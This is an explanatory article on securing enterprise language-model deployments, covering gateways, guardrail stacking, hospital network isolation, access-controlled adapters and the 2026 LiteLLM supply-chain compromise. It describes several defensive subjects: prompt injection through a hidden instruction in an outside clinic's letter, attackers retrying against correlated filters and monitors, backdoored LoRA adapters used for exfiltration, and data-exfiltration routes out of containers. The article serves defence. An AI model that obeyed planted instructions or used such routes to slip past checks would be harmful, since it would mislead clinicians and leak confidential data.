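# Securing enterprise language models with runtime layers and modular hosting

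## What a runtime layer around a language model does and whom it must stop

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, which number in the billions for most models in commercial use, and anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell answers over the internet. An organisation that runs a model itself needs a serving engine, such as the widely used vLLM, to load the weights and compute answers, often for many users at once.

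Organisations that deploy a model at any scale usually place software between it and its users. Every request and answer should pass through this runtime layer, which consists of modules, replaceable parts that each do one task, such as authentication, filtering or logging. A guardrail is a module that checks prompts or answers against a policy and can block or change them. A gateway is a runtime layer that callers reach over the network. It forwards their requests to one or more models and holds the credentials for those models. The whole arrangement has no agreed name. Companies sell and researchers study its parts as gateways, guardrail frameworks, serving engines and confidential runtimes.

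The layer is meant to prevent misuse of the model and leaks of the organisation's data. If the model is worth stealing, the layer should also prevent people from copying it. Modules are much better at preventing misuse than theft, and following a single request through them shows why.

### One request, from application to log

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer pastes a customer's complaint, including a card number, into an internal application and asks for a draft reply. The application sends the text to the company's gateway. Gateways vary from firm to firm, but PayPal's is unusually well documented. Its engineers Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) describe it from end to end in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*.

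Authentication comes first. The application presents a credential, and the module looks up the person or program behind it. Because the module checks only identity, it can reject a stranger or a former employee but cannot distinguish a reasonable question from a harmful one. At PayPal, applications present an internal credential. Outside model vendors' keys stay behind the gateway, which obtains the right key for each request and never returns it to the caller, so a leaked application configuration does not expose a vendor's key.

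The input check examines the text of the prompt. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, describes input filters as the main defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will process). PayPal's check instead looks for personal and payment data that should not reach an outside vendor, using pattern rules and a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. If it finds the card number, it could block the request, mask the number, or replace it with an invented number of the same format and restore the real one in the answer. Masking can spoil the task, since a model cannot apply an age rule to a blacked-out date. The check's accuracy varies with the type of data, and Sasidharan and colleagues do not claim that it catches everything. PayPal applies it only to uses whose data classification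 requires it.

The routing module then chooses which model answers. It can refuse a request because of the model named, the caller's permissions or the caller's spending so far. PayPal's gateway gives the same "not found" reply for a forbidden model as for one that does not exist, so callers cannot discover hidden models by trying names. Rate limits also belong at this end of the layer. Red Hat presents them as a way to slow attackers who send masses of queries to extract weights or training data.

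The serving engine receives the requests that pass the earlier checks. If the chosen model belongs to a vendor, the engine runs on the vendor's machines and the insurer's layer cannot monitor it. If the insurer hosts an open-weight model, only the engine holds the prompt, the answer and the weights together in memory. Red Hat advises running the engine in isolation, at least inside a container, because it handles untrusted input and may load a malicious model. The engine ordinarily enforces no content policy, though researchers have built pluggable checks that run inside it.

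An output check examines the answer before the claims handler sees it, and can withhold harmful text or remove confidential material. A check that needs the full answer delays the response, because models send answers in pieces as they compute them and the check must hold those pieces back. By default, PayPal's gateway passes the pieces through a filter that translates formats and counts tokens (the word fragments by which vendors charge). It processes the response text further only where a data-protection policy requires it.

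The log comes last, so it cannot block the request it records, but it can give a security team grounds to block the next one. Red Hat wants it to include rejected prompts and triggered guardrails. PayPal's usage records attribute each request and its cost to a caller, while its metrics service works on a mirrored copy of the text and does not keep the content. Without the text, investigators have little to reconstruct an attack from, but storing prompts creates another collection of secrets to protect.

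For every component, the PayPal team asked what happens to a request if that component breaks. The gateway rejects the request ("fails closed") if an access or data-protection check breaks, but lets traffic continue if the metrics service does. This matters for security as well as reliability, because if requests went through whenever a check broke, an attacker could bypass the check by overloading it.

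By September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. In a benchmark of its core path against a simulated model, it added 4 milliseconds to the median request and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These are the builders' own measurements. Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that guardrails that call a second model add more delay, because each decision has to wait for that model to answer.

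### Why the checks stand outside the model

An organisation could instead let each application connect to each vendor and handle its own security. According to PayPal's engineers, long-lived vendor keys then spread through the applications with no central place to revoke them, switching models means rewriting code, nobody controls total spending, and every team filters and logs in its own way. With a gateway, one policy covers all applications, and adding a model or changing a budget only requires editing validated data. The gateway also leaves the model unchanged, whereas training a rule into the model's weights takes time and computing power, has to be repeated for each new model, and is impossible for a customer who only buys access to the model's outputs.

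*Towards a Middleware for Large Language Models* (Guran, Knauf and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea. Middleware is software that connects other programs and handles their common tasks. Guran's group wanted to help enterprises host models themselves, for privacy, cost and the freedom to adapt a model to their field. They proposed five components: a registry of users and their permissions, a scheduler that assigns work to machines, a cache, an observability component that monitors inputs and outputs for drift, and an explainability component meant to reduce false answers. Because some explainability techniques need extensive changes to the model, they took a basic modular approach, using only "non-invasive" techniques and placing interceptors in the flow of data.

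The proposal had little on security. It gave each user a key and a certificate listing the permitted services, and it warned that a shared cache could leak answers from services that some users may not use. The prototype included the registries and service selection but had no scheduling of its own. The main experiment tested usefulness. When asked to add ten numbers, Llama 3 got none of 100 sums right alone and 97 right with a calculator attached.

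Working systems have since settled many of the details the proposal left open. PayPal's is the largest described here, but the pattern also suits small institutions. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) presents a campus gateway called Routiium, which authenticates students, gives them one interface to several models, logs each turn and accepts new policies without a restart. Queries to local models never leave the campus network.

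### The reference monitor

The reference monitor is an old computer security standard for software that stands between users and something valuable. It is a small trusted checker through which every relevant operation must pass. Saha and colleagues credit its three conditions to Anderson: the system invokes the checker on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) adds that checking once per session is not enough because the facts behind a permission may change, as they would if the claims handler left the company that day.

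*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the conditions to a proxy that screens a model's calls to outside tools. The proxy is the only route to the tools, it runs in a separate process that the model cannot modify, and its rules are deterministic, so engineers can test each one in isolation.

An old application that still holds a vendor's key can bypass the gateway by calling the vendor directly, so the gateway never filters the request. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes one remedy for cloud infrastructure, in which every path that can change the infrastructure rejects any credential except the broker's own. PayPal also limits direct access by withholding vendor keys from applications. Still, no module can establish by itself that there are no other routes, because that depends on the network and on who holds which keys. *From Intent to Execution Grant* therefore lists the absence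 of other routes among the assumptions that a deployment must satisfy.

Running a checker in a separate process protects it from tampering by the model and ordinary users, but an administrator of the same computer can still stop or replace it.

Guardrails fare worst on verification. Authentication and routing can come close to the old standard because a permission lookup is short and has a definite right answer. But a guardrail that judges meaning is often itself a language model, and nobody knows how to verify billions of weights in Anderson's sense. Pattern rules can be inspected, but they are shallow. Saha's group concede that an adversary can get around the pattern matcher in their own monitor, and that it resists tampering only partially.

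Some developers write the rule into the prompt instead of using a separate checker. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of AI agents as operating systems, explains that such a rule cannot serve as a reference monitor because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. The check must run outside the model, but that is not enough. It must also cover every path, and a second model acting as monitor still reads text that the attacker may have written.

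### Four attackers and four targets

A module binds only those who pass through it. That makes access the useful way to sort attackers, ahead of skill or motive.

When a user can only send queries, every query passes through every module. The same is true for an outsider with a stolen password, except that the authentication module identifies them as the account's owner. Designers build most guardrails against attackers who have only this query access.

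An attacker who compromises the runtime layer bypasses its checks and may obtain the credentials they protected. Centralising the vendor keys in a gateway removes them from hundreds of applications but makes the gateway a much more valuable target. One response is to run the gateway's sensitive code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed to stop the rest of the machine from reading its memory. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) presents such a design.

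Someone who controls the host machine, such as an administrator or a cloud provider's employee, doesn't need to query the model to get its weights. The weights are in memory while the engine runs, and that person can read them there unless special hardware prevents it.

The last attacker has a copy of the model, from a public download, a stolen file or a product that shipped with the model inside. This attacker can run the copy without going through the owner's gateway.

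These people also want different things. Reverse engineering means working out something hidden about a system from what one can observe of it, and here it has at least four possible targets. The first is the guardrail's policy, the set of rules that determines what the runtime layer blocks. The second is the model's behaviour, or how it answers, which an attacker can copy by distillation, meaning training another model on those answers. The third is the model's architecture, including the number and width of its layers. The fourth is its weights, which are the model itself. Taking the weights or copying the behaviour without the owner's permission is called model extraction.

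| Attacker | Guardrail's policy | Behaviour | Structure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with queries only | Probes for what the layer refuses | Collects answers and trains a copy | Infers parts, if answers carry enough detail | Out of reach, apart from fragments |
| Someone who compromises the layer | Reads it, or switches it off | Queries without limits and reads other users' exchanges | As for a user, without the limits | Out of reach if the engine runs elsewhere |
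| Someone who controls the host | Reads it if the layer runs there | Runs the model at will | Reads it from memory or disk | Reads them, unless hardware protects them |
| Holder of a copy | Finds it only if it came with the copy | Runs the model at will | Has it | Has them, unless encryption or obfuscation protects them |

An attacker can succeed against one target without succeeding against the others. A company may train a passable imitation of a rival's model without learning anything exact about its weights, and a user may work out which words trigger a filter without yet stealing anything. But the policy is often worth learning first, because it shows an attacker how to get at the other targets.

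### What two filters are worth

The usual advice for stopping an attacker who does pass through the layer is to stack several filters. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, so 1% of harmful requests get through both. If both fail on the same requests, the second filter adds nothing and 10% still get through.

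Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases between. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the two filters' errors, the share that passes both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two filters that each let 10% through, this comes to 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, so a correlation of one half lets 5.5% through. Correlation makes the second filter less useful, but that filter still helps as long as it catches anything the first lets through.

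*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect in related checks, which approve or block actions proposed by an AI agent. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked, and counted referral to a human as a catch. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time (29 actions), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 in the formula above. A layer of fixed pattern rules missed 13.4% on its own, but combined with one of those judges it missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. So adding a weaker filter of a different kind can help more than adding another good one of the same kind. Yang also found that extra rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges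 had let through.

These are averages over fixed test cases, and nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the checks. An attacker can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who has learned the policy will do better than that. Even without an attacker, the rule layer's miss rate rose to 52.9% on cases from areas the default rules weren't written for. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise caution that rates measured one filter at a time do not predict how well the full stack will withstand an attack.

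Stacking filters can also block more of honest users' requests, since a request must pass every filter. Two filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests will together block up to 4%.

### Threats that never reach the layer

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 papers and other references and catalogued 52 threats, six to the development of a model and 46 to its operation. Eighteen of the 46 are ways of getting malicious prompts to the model, which are the threats guardrails mainly address. Others bypass the request path, including attacks that flip bits in the memory holding the model, leaks of information from graphics processors, and theft of the keys that applications use to reach a model.

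The review also matches 47 defensive techniques to eleven attack strategies. Eight of the techniques are input and output checks. In the review's table, all eight reduce attacks through direct prompts and through indirect ones, which arrive inside a web page or an email, and malicious input detection also helps against poisoned data. The table lists none of the eight as a defense against insiders, stolen credentials, malware or side channels (inference from timing, power use and similar traces). It does list authentication as a defense against insiders and stolen credentials. Trusted execution environments are listed as reducing reverse engineering, malware and side channels, but not prompt attacks. The table does not list authentication, access control, logging, resource limits or any of the eight content checks as a defense against reverse engineering.

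The reviewers use "reverse engineering" more narrowly than the four targets above, mainly to mean taking apart a model that runs on a user's device. They list copying a model through queries as a separate threat. The blank cells are unsurprising under this definition, because someone who has the device can query the model without a rate limit and inspect its files directly.

Moia and colleagues conclude that there is no "silver bullet" and recommend combining several defences, though they had not determined how to assess the combined effect. The choice of host changes which defences matter. Running the model on a user's device keeps that user's data local but exposes the model's weights and structure. Running it on a server hides them from users but lets attackers target it from anywhere. A rented cloud server comes with security tools that are ready to switch on, but it also adds insiders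 whom the model's owner neither knows nor controls. An organisation that hosts the model on its own premises avoids depending on a cloud provider, but it has to buy, install and configure the firewall, authentication, access control and rate limits itself.

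## A hospital server that isolates an open-weight model

Radiologists spend much of their day writing reports, which a language model could correct, translate or simplify. But the reports are patient data, and hospitals in many countries don't let staff send clinical data to an outside AI service. University Hospital Bonn in Germany therefore runs an open-weight model on its own server and relies mainly on the network around the model for protection. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which started with a one-week pilot and is now a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* covers a similar project at a university hospital in Magdeburg.

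Data can leak even when the model is hosted locally, because the server still runs open-source programs, ready-made software images and model-loading code written by outsiders. Any of these could contain a flaw or hidden code that sends data elsewhere. The Bonn team assumed that an attacker would eventually get into some part of the system, so they designed the network to stop a compromised part from sending the data it read anywhere.

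### One server, three network zones

The hardware is a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), each with 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. For the pilot, it ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Even at one byte per weight, the model would need 671 GB, which is more than the GPUs can hold. The team used a quantised version, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

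The software runs in containers, which give each program its own files and network connections but share the host's operating system kernel. Nginx proxies control access and direct traffic, Open WebUI provides the chat page and user accounts, vLLM runs the model, and Prometheus and Grafana monitor the system. Nowak and colleagues do not describe a guardrail among these components. Because the model is separate from the rest, the hospital can replace it without redesigning the security. The team's public deployment package includes settings for smaller models that fit on one consumer GPU.

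The containers sit in three network zones. The entry zone holds the proxy that staff reach from their browsers, and it accepts traffic only from the hospital's intranet. Behind it, an internal network connects the chat page to the serving engine. This network has no routed gateway, so no device forwards its traffic to other networks. An optional exit zone holds "airlocks", proxies that each permit one narrow connection, such as the one to the hospital's user directory for checking logins. The host's firewall, whose rules sit outside the containers, also filters traffic that the containers try to forward.

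### A compromised container tries to send data out

Suppose an attacker has inserted malicious code into a library that vLLM uses. The code runs inside the engine's container and can read every prompt. Some prompts include reports with patients' names, because the hospital approved the system for unanonymised data. The code copies a report and tries to connect to a server on the internet.

The missing route stops it. The container's network has no path to a public address, so the connection fails before any data leaves.

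If an administrator attaches that container to a second network by mistake, the traffic can leave the container, but the host's firewall drops it because the destination is not on the list. An attacker with full control of the container still does not control the firewall's rules. The system also monitors its own isolation and fails closed, in the sense used for PayPal's gateway, by shutting containers down if a forbidden outward connection becomes possible.

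The code could instead try to send data out through the airlock. The directory proxy connects only to a fixed internal address and verifies the server's certificate, so the attacker would have to hide the data in traffic to the directory server and then retrieve it from there.

A container escape would be more serious. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker become an administrator of the host and delete the firewall rules. Bonn reduces this risk by removing container privileges that aren't needed. Senges (2026), in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, acknowledges that virtual machines would probably provide stronger isolation. Synacktiv, the security firm where Senges works, chose containers anyway because virtual machines with direct GPU access run slower and are harder to manage.

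Synacktiv's design is stricter than Bonn's in some respects. The engine's container has no network access and communicates through a local socket file, and each team gets its own GPU. Bonn could not give each department its own GPU because its pilot model was spread across all eight. Senges still found a shared weak point in Nvidia's driver. Programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's standard computing platform, need access to a single device file that manages memory across all the GPUs in the machine, so an exploit there might expose another team's data. Switching to Vulkan, an alternative to CUDA, removed the need for that file. It slowed prompt processing by 2% to 9% and barely affected answer generation.

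Patient data could also leave through a doctor's browser. The server's firewall controls containers, not the computers on which staff read the answers. An attacker who took over the chat page could add a script that tells the browser to send the text elsewhere, which may work if that computer has internet access. Nowak and colleagues include malicious scripts among their threats and hardened the proxy against attacks on the web application, but the outbound tests they list start from containers and do not cover this route.

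### What the pilot measured

The hospital set conditions before doctors could use the system. The data protection officer capped chat storage at 30 days, which also limits what a thief could find. The information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff. The compliance department required a course on AI, and the chat page admits only accounts of people who have completed it.

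Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them residents, used the system for one week in July 2025. They had ten prompt templates for tasks such as correcting a report, translating it, explaining it to a patient or suggesting diagnostic codes, and they used whichever they found helpful.

The system passed all its automated security tests, which checked that containers could not reach public addresses, that the firewall rules and airlock exceptions were exactly as specified, and that the shutdown worked. The monitor detected no outside connection during the pilot. These results are good evidence that the controls work as configured, and the tests can catch an update that breaks them. But the results are weak evidence that the system would withstand an attack, because Nowak and colleagues report no attempt by a skilled attacker to escape from a container, take over the chat page or read another user's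 conversations.

The model took a median of 3.13 seconds to start answering and then produced about 25 tokens a second. Users gave stability a median rating of 10 out of 10 and speed a 7. But the load was light, with at most 40 requests in an hour and two at once, so a hospital with 10,000 potential users can learn very little about capacity from these results.

Radiologists reported no critical errors in six of the ten tasks. Nowak and colleagues define a critical error as an invention, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if uncorrected. The model did worst at drafting a conclusion from a list of findings, where three of the 16 people who tried it saw at least one critical error. Translation received the highest quality rating, 9.5 out of 10, but only two people had used it. The users judged the errors themselves, without an independent panel. Network isolation doesn't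 prevent these errors, because the model's conclusions reach the doctor through a permitted connection whether or not they are correct.

### An adapter for each department

Bonn's internal network does not control which departments can get which information from the model. This is harmless while the model is trained only on public data. If the hospital trained it on psychiatric records, however, a radiologist with a valid login might be able to extract those records with ordinary questions. Isolating the network would not prevent this, because the data would never leave the hospital.

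IBM's secure-inference project addresses this problem by keeping each department's knowledge in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. One copy of the base model can therefore serve many adapters, whereas a separate full model for each department would be expensive.

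Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, in *Secure LLM inference*, divide confidential training data by security domain (finance, personnel, engineering) and train an adapter on each part. When a request arrives, the gateway checks the caller's signed token, looks up the person's role and applies a policy that lists the adapters that role may use. It compares the question with the descriptions of only those adapters and picks the closest match, so a poor match can produce a poor answer but should not give access to a forbidden adapter. Callers without permission get an answer from the base model alone.

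The tutorial *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters* gives two users different access to three adapters on a one-billion-weight model. Alice may use the adapters for IBM's z17 mainframe and Power systems, and Charlie may use the one for its FlashSystem storage. If Charlie asks about the z17, the base model answers. Every reply carries the base model's name, so an administrator has to check the logs to see which adapter ran.

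Venkatesh and colleagues claim that unauthorised users cannot reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances", but they do not test this or measure leakage in the demonstration. The demonstration could not have leaked secret adapters because all of those it uses are publicly downloadable. The claim fails if someone can bypass or take over the gateway, because the engine behind it has access to all three adapters. An adapter system therefore needs something like Bonn's network zones around it.

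Separate adapters also require more computation and maintenance as the number of roles grows, as *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out in proposing a method that needs no fine-tuning. Roles multiply quickly. In IBM's own example, a partner, a contractor and an executive should each get a different amount of detail about the same product plan. A company could instead keep the facts in documents and give the model only those the user may read. Venkatesh and colleagues consider document permissions too coarse for complex questions, but a company can withdraw a document at once, whereas removing a fact from an adapter generally means retraining the adapter.

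*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a different scheme, which puts access control next to the model. A small trained component links a secret token to one adapter. A request with the right token gets the private knowledge. Any other request goes to an adapter trained to remove or disguise personal data, so an outsider gets a sanitised answer instead of a general one.

Adapters are also a risk, since an organisation may download one that somebody else made. Hepburn (2026) warns in *LoRA backdoor threat* that a 35 MB adapter file can turn a trusted model into a covert way to send data out. Hepburn writes for Red Hat, which sells protection against this. IBM's permission check would not detect such a file, because it verifies who may use an adapter, not what the adapter does. Bonn's network would at least block a direct connection from the server to the attacker.

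### Removing the cloud connections

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) starts from a different weakness, the default settings of gateway software. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that links a user's chat accounts to language models. OpenClaw comes with more than 20 chat platforms and more than 40 cloud model providers, each of which becomes active as soon as someone enters credentials for it. It also accepts community plug-ins without checking signatures. Metere considers these defaults right for hobbyists but unacceptable for a hospital or a bank, where one careless setting could send confidential text to an outside company.

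He thinks switching the connections off is not enough, because an upgrade or a new employee may switch them on again. His modified version deletes 78 modules from the program, including 45 for cloud models and 25 for chat services, and keeps 35 that can work locally. In strict mode, the gateway loads a module only if its description has a valid signature from a signer the organisation has approved for that level of sensitivity.

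Bonn's firewall would stop a malicious plug-in from connecting to the internet, but the plug-in could still read conversations or change answers inside the hospital. Bonn's chat software, Open WebUI, does not require signed modules, according to Metere's survey of public documentation.

Enclawed also labels data by sensitivity and follows the Bell-LaPadula rules, a security model from the 1970s. Each label has a rank $\ell$ and a set of compartments $C$, such as finance or legal. Label $a$ dominates label $b$ when

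$$\ell_a \ge \ell_b \quad\text{and}\quad C_b \subseteq C_a.$$

A program may read data only if its own label dominates the data's label, and it may write only to a destination whose label dominates its own. A program cleared for patient records could not write to a channel marked for general internal use, even if both were on the same isolated network. But enclawed serves a single user, whom Metere assumes to have the organisation's highest clearance, and it does not include identity verification. It controls where data flows, but would need more work before it could separate Bonn's departments.

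Each entry in the audit log includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. But deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, so Metere recommends sending copies to another system.

His outbound filter has a larger gap. It replaces the standard function JavaScript programs use to fetch web addresses, and it refuses any address not on a list. A module can bypass the filter by opening a raw network connection or starting another program. Metere acknowledges this and tells organisations to add controls in the operating system's kernel. Bonn's host firewall is one such control.

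The evidence for enclawed comes from 204 automated tests, 58 of which simulate attacks. All pass, and the tests uncovered defects during development, including a way for a plug-in to replace the outbound filter. But Metere wrote the software and published the tests through his own consulting firm, and no outside attacker took part. The design also fits poorly with his argument that "defaults are policy", because the software starts in a permissive mode, which only warns about unsigned modules, unless the organisation sets an environment variable to select strict mode.

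### Public models and private adapters

These controls all protect data that passes through the system. Bonn doesn't need to hide the pilot's base model, DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can download it. Nowak and colleagues also published their deployment package and prompt templates, so an attacker with enough hardware can build a close copy of the pilot system and experiment on it for months without any of those attempts appearing in the hospital's logs.

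Such practice could help an attacker who never breaks into the hospital's network. For example, a letter from an outside clinic could contain a hidden instruction to leave one finding out of the summary. The attacker could test thousands of wordings at home and send only the one that worked best. The hospital's firewall would still keep the data inside, but the doctor might receive a summary without that finding. Nowak and colleagues argue that a future AI agent limited to internal clinical databases would face less risk of this kind because it would process trusted data. The risk is probably lower than for an agent that reads the web, but a patient's file often contains documents from outside, and storing them in an internal database does not make their text trustworthy.

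The attacker can study the chat software and the proxies in the same way. But publishing the design lets other hospitals inspect and reuse it, and a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. Changing the model would make some of the attacker's work obsolete.

University Hospital Bonn (2025) announced that its researchers had released code for both training and using models, after an earlier study of extracting findings from chest X-ray reports. However, weights that a hospital trains on patient records can reveal something about those records. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) brings together 15 attacks that try to determine whether a particular record $x$ was in the training data of an adapted model $\mathcal{M}$. Each attack computes a score $S(x;\mathcal{M})$, for instance from the probability the model assigns to the text, and classifies the record as training data if the score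 exceeds a threshold.

Any model can predict common phrases well, which can mislead a test that uses predictability to infer whether a record was in the training data. Several of the attacks therefore use the original model as a reference, which is available to an attacker when the base model is public. If the adapted model predicts a report far better than the original does, the report was probably in the adapter's training data. The attacker needs a candidate record and enough access to the adapted model to make this comparison, but a positive result could itself be sensitive. If the adapter was trained only on cancer patients' records, it would indicate that the person had cancer.

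An administrator of the server can more easily copy the adapter. The files in IBM's tutorial are about 10 to 50 MB each, small enough to attach to some emails. Routing rules determine which adapter answers a request, but they don't encrypt the file. Bonn's firewall would block an upload from a container, but an administrator of the host can change the firewall or carry the file out on a USB stick. Neither Bonn's server nor IBM's demonstration uses protected hardware or weight obfuscation to prevent copying.

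## LiteLLM: a gateway that stores an organisation's model keys

The Bonn hospital runs one model on its own server. Many companies instead pay several vendors for access to their models, so they have no weights to guard. A thief would want the keys that let the companies' applications use those models and run up charges. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway maintained by a company of the same name, stores these keys in one place. In 2026 attackers twice got malicious code into its official releases, and researchers found several flaws in the program itself.

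### One interface to 140 providers

Model vendors require different request formats and offer different extra features. LiteLLM hides most of these differences. According to GitGuardian's *LiteLLM API Key*, applications send every request in OpenAI's format, and the gateway passes it on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock or another provider. LiteLLM supports about 140 providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. To try another vendor, a developer changes the model's name in the request and can leave most of the application unchanged.

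The translation has to be exact, and mistakes can be hard to notice. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved some instructions within requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sent through Bedrock. The answers stayed correct, but costs rose. Vendors charge less for recently processed text that is still in their cache, and after the move much of each conversation no longer matched the cached copy. LiteLLM (2026) reported that the cache hit rate of the customers who complained fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, while their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The company took six days to release a fix.

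The gateway needs a vendor's key to forward a request. Because it holds that key for everyone, it has to control who uses it, so it issues virtual keys, which work only at the gateway and have their own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. Administrators control these settings, while other users get limited or read-only access. An administrator with the master key can also log in and delete any virtual key. To enforce the budgets, the gateway has to record what each key has spent.

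If a developer accidentally publishes a virtual key with a budget of $50 a day, whoever finds it can spend up to that amount on the permitted models until an administrator deletes the key. Deleting it doesn't affect any other application. If the developer had published the vendor's own key, the finder could have spent as much as the vendor allowed, and the company would have had to replace the key in every application that used it.

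But the vendor keys still exist, and one database now holds them all. Check Point, a security company that examined LiteLLM, told TechRadar that these keys give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required".

### Guardrails that run in parallel

The gateway is also a convenient place for guardrails because every request passes through it. In March 2026, Traefik, which makes another gateway, introduced a pipeline that runs several checks at the same time.

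Suppose a company uses three. A pattern search for card numbers takes 20 milliseconds, a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks takes 120, and a language model that judges whether the request fits company policy takes 400. Run one after another, they delay the request by 540 milliseconds. Run in parallel, they delay it by 400, the time of the slowest check. For checks that take times $t_i$,

$$T_{\text{sequence}}=\sum_i t_i,\qquad T_{\text{parallel}}=\max_i t_i.$$

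A fourth check that took 300 milliseconds would add no delay, although the company would still pay for the computing. Only a faster language model would reduce the delay, so speeding up the card search would not help.

Traefik's pipeline blocks a request that fails a critical check but only logs one that fails an optional check. If the company makes the jailbreak classifier critical and the policy judge optional, a request that fails only the judge's check still reaches the model. Making a new guardrail optional is a sensible way to test it, since the company can count its false alarms before letting it block requests. The optional setting is a poor choice for a check that looks for patient data, because logging the failure doesn't stop the data from reaching the model.

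Parallel checks also all receive the same original text, so the card search can't mask the card number before the judge receives it, as it could if the checks ran in sequence. If an outside company runs the judge, that company receives the number too.

LiteLLM lets customers add their own guardrails, and in March 2026 it reported a bug that exposed API keys through some of them. These guardrails returned the whole request they had received, including the headers that carry the caller's credentials, and LiteLLM wrote the result to its logs with API keys in plain text. Administrators could see the keys in the spending records, and so could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the traces. The company's report lists the incident's duration as unknown.

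### March: a stolen publishing credential

All of these controls work only if nobody has altered the gateway's code. Users get LiteLLM from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, or as a Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program with the other software it needs. In a supply-chain attack, someone who can publish a package or image under LiteLLM's name can run code inside its users' networks without breaking into each one.

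The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. A group known as TeamPCP took over Trivy's releases on 19 March, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). LiteLLM used Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses in that pipeline: it did not fix which version of Trivy it used, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment stored long-lived publishing credentials. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials, which a scanner does not need.

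The attackers used a stolen PyPI credential to bypass the pipeline, uploading version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon after. Researchers at the security firm Endor Labs pointed out in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that neither version matched the public source code. The added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, then sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. In 1.82.7 the code ran when a program loaded the infected file, while in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program.

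The second method exposed the attack because a mistake in the startup file set off an ever-growing number of processes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) describes how this crashed a system at FutureSearch, a company that used LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026) credits one of its engineers with first flagging the release. Without the mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

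Customers who ran the official Docker image were safe, because LiteLLM pins each dependency in that image to an exact version and the image did not rely on the compromised packages. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk, however, because other software could install it as an unpinned dependency.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes and HackerNoon roughly 45, but Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. Integrity360 also says FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, but by the two shorter estimates PyPI had already blocked it by then. A company checking its exposure should use the widest window. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package with Python's installer between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

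Estimates of the number of exposed organisations are closer together. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports this figure and an estimate of close to 2,500 organisations from CloudSEK, another security firm. A large company can own several domains, and a domain's presence in the archive does not prove that anyone used its credentials. So 2,500 is a reasonable estimate of the number of organisations exposed, but probably too high for the number harmed.

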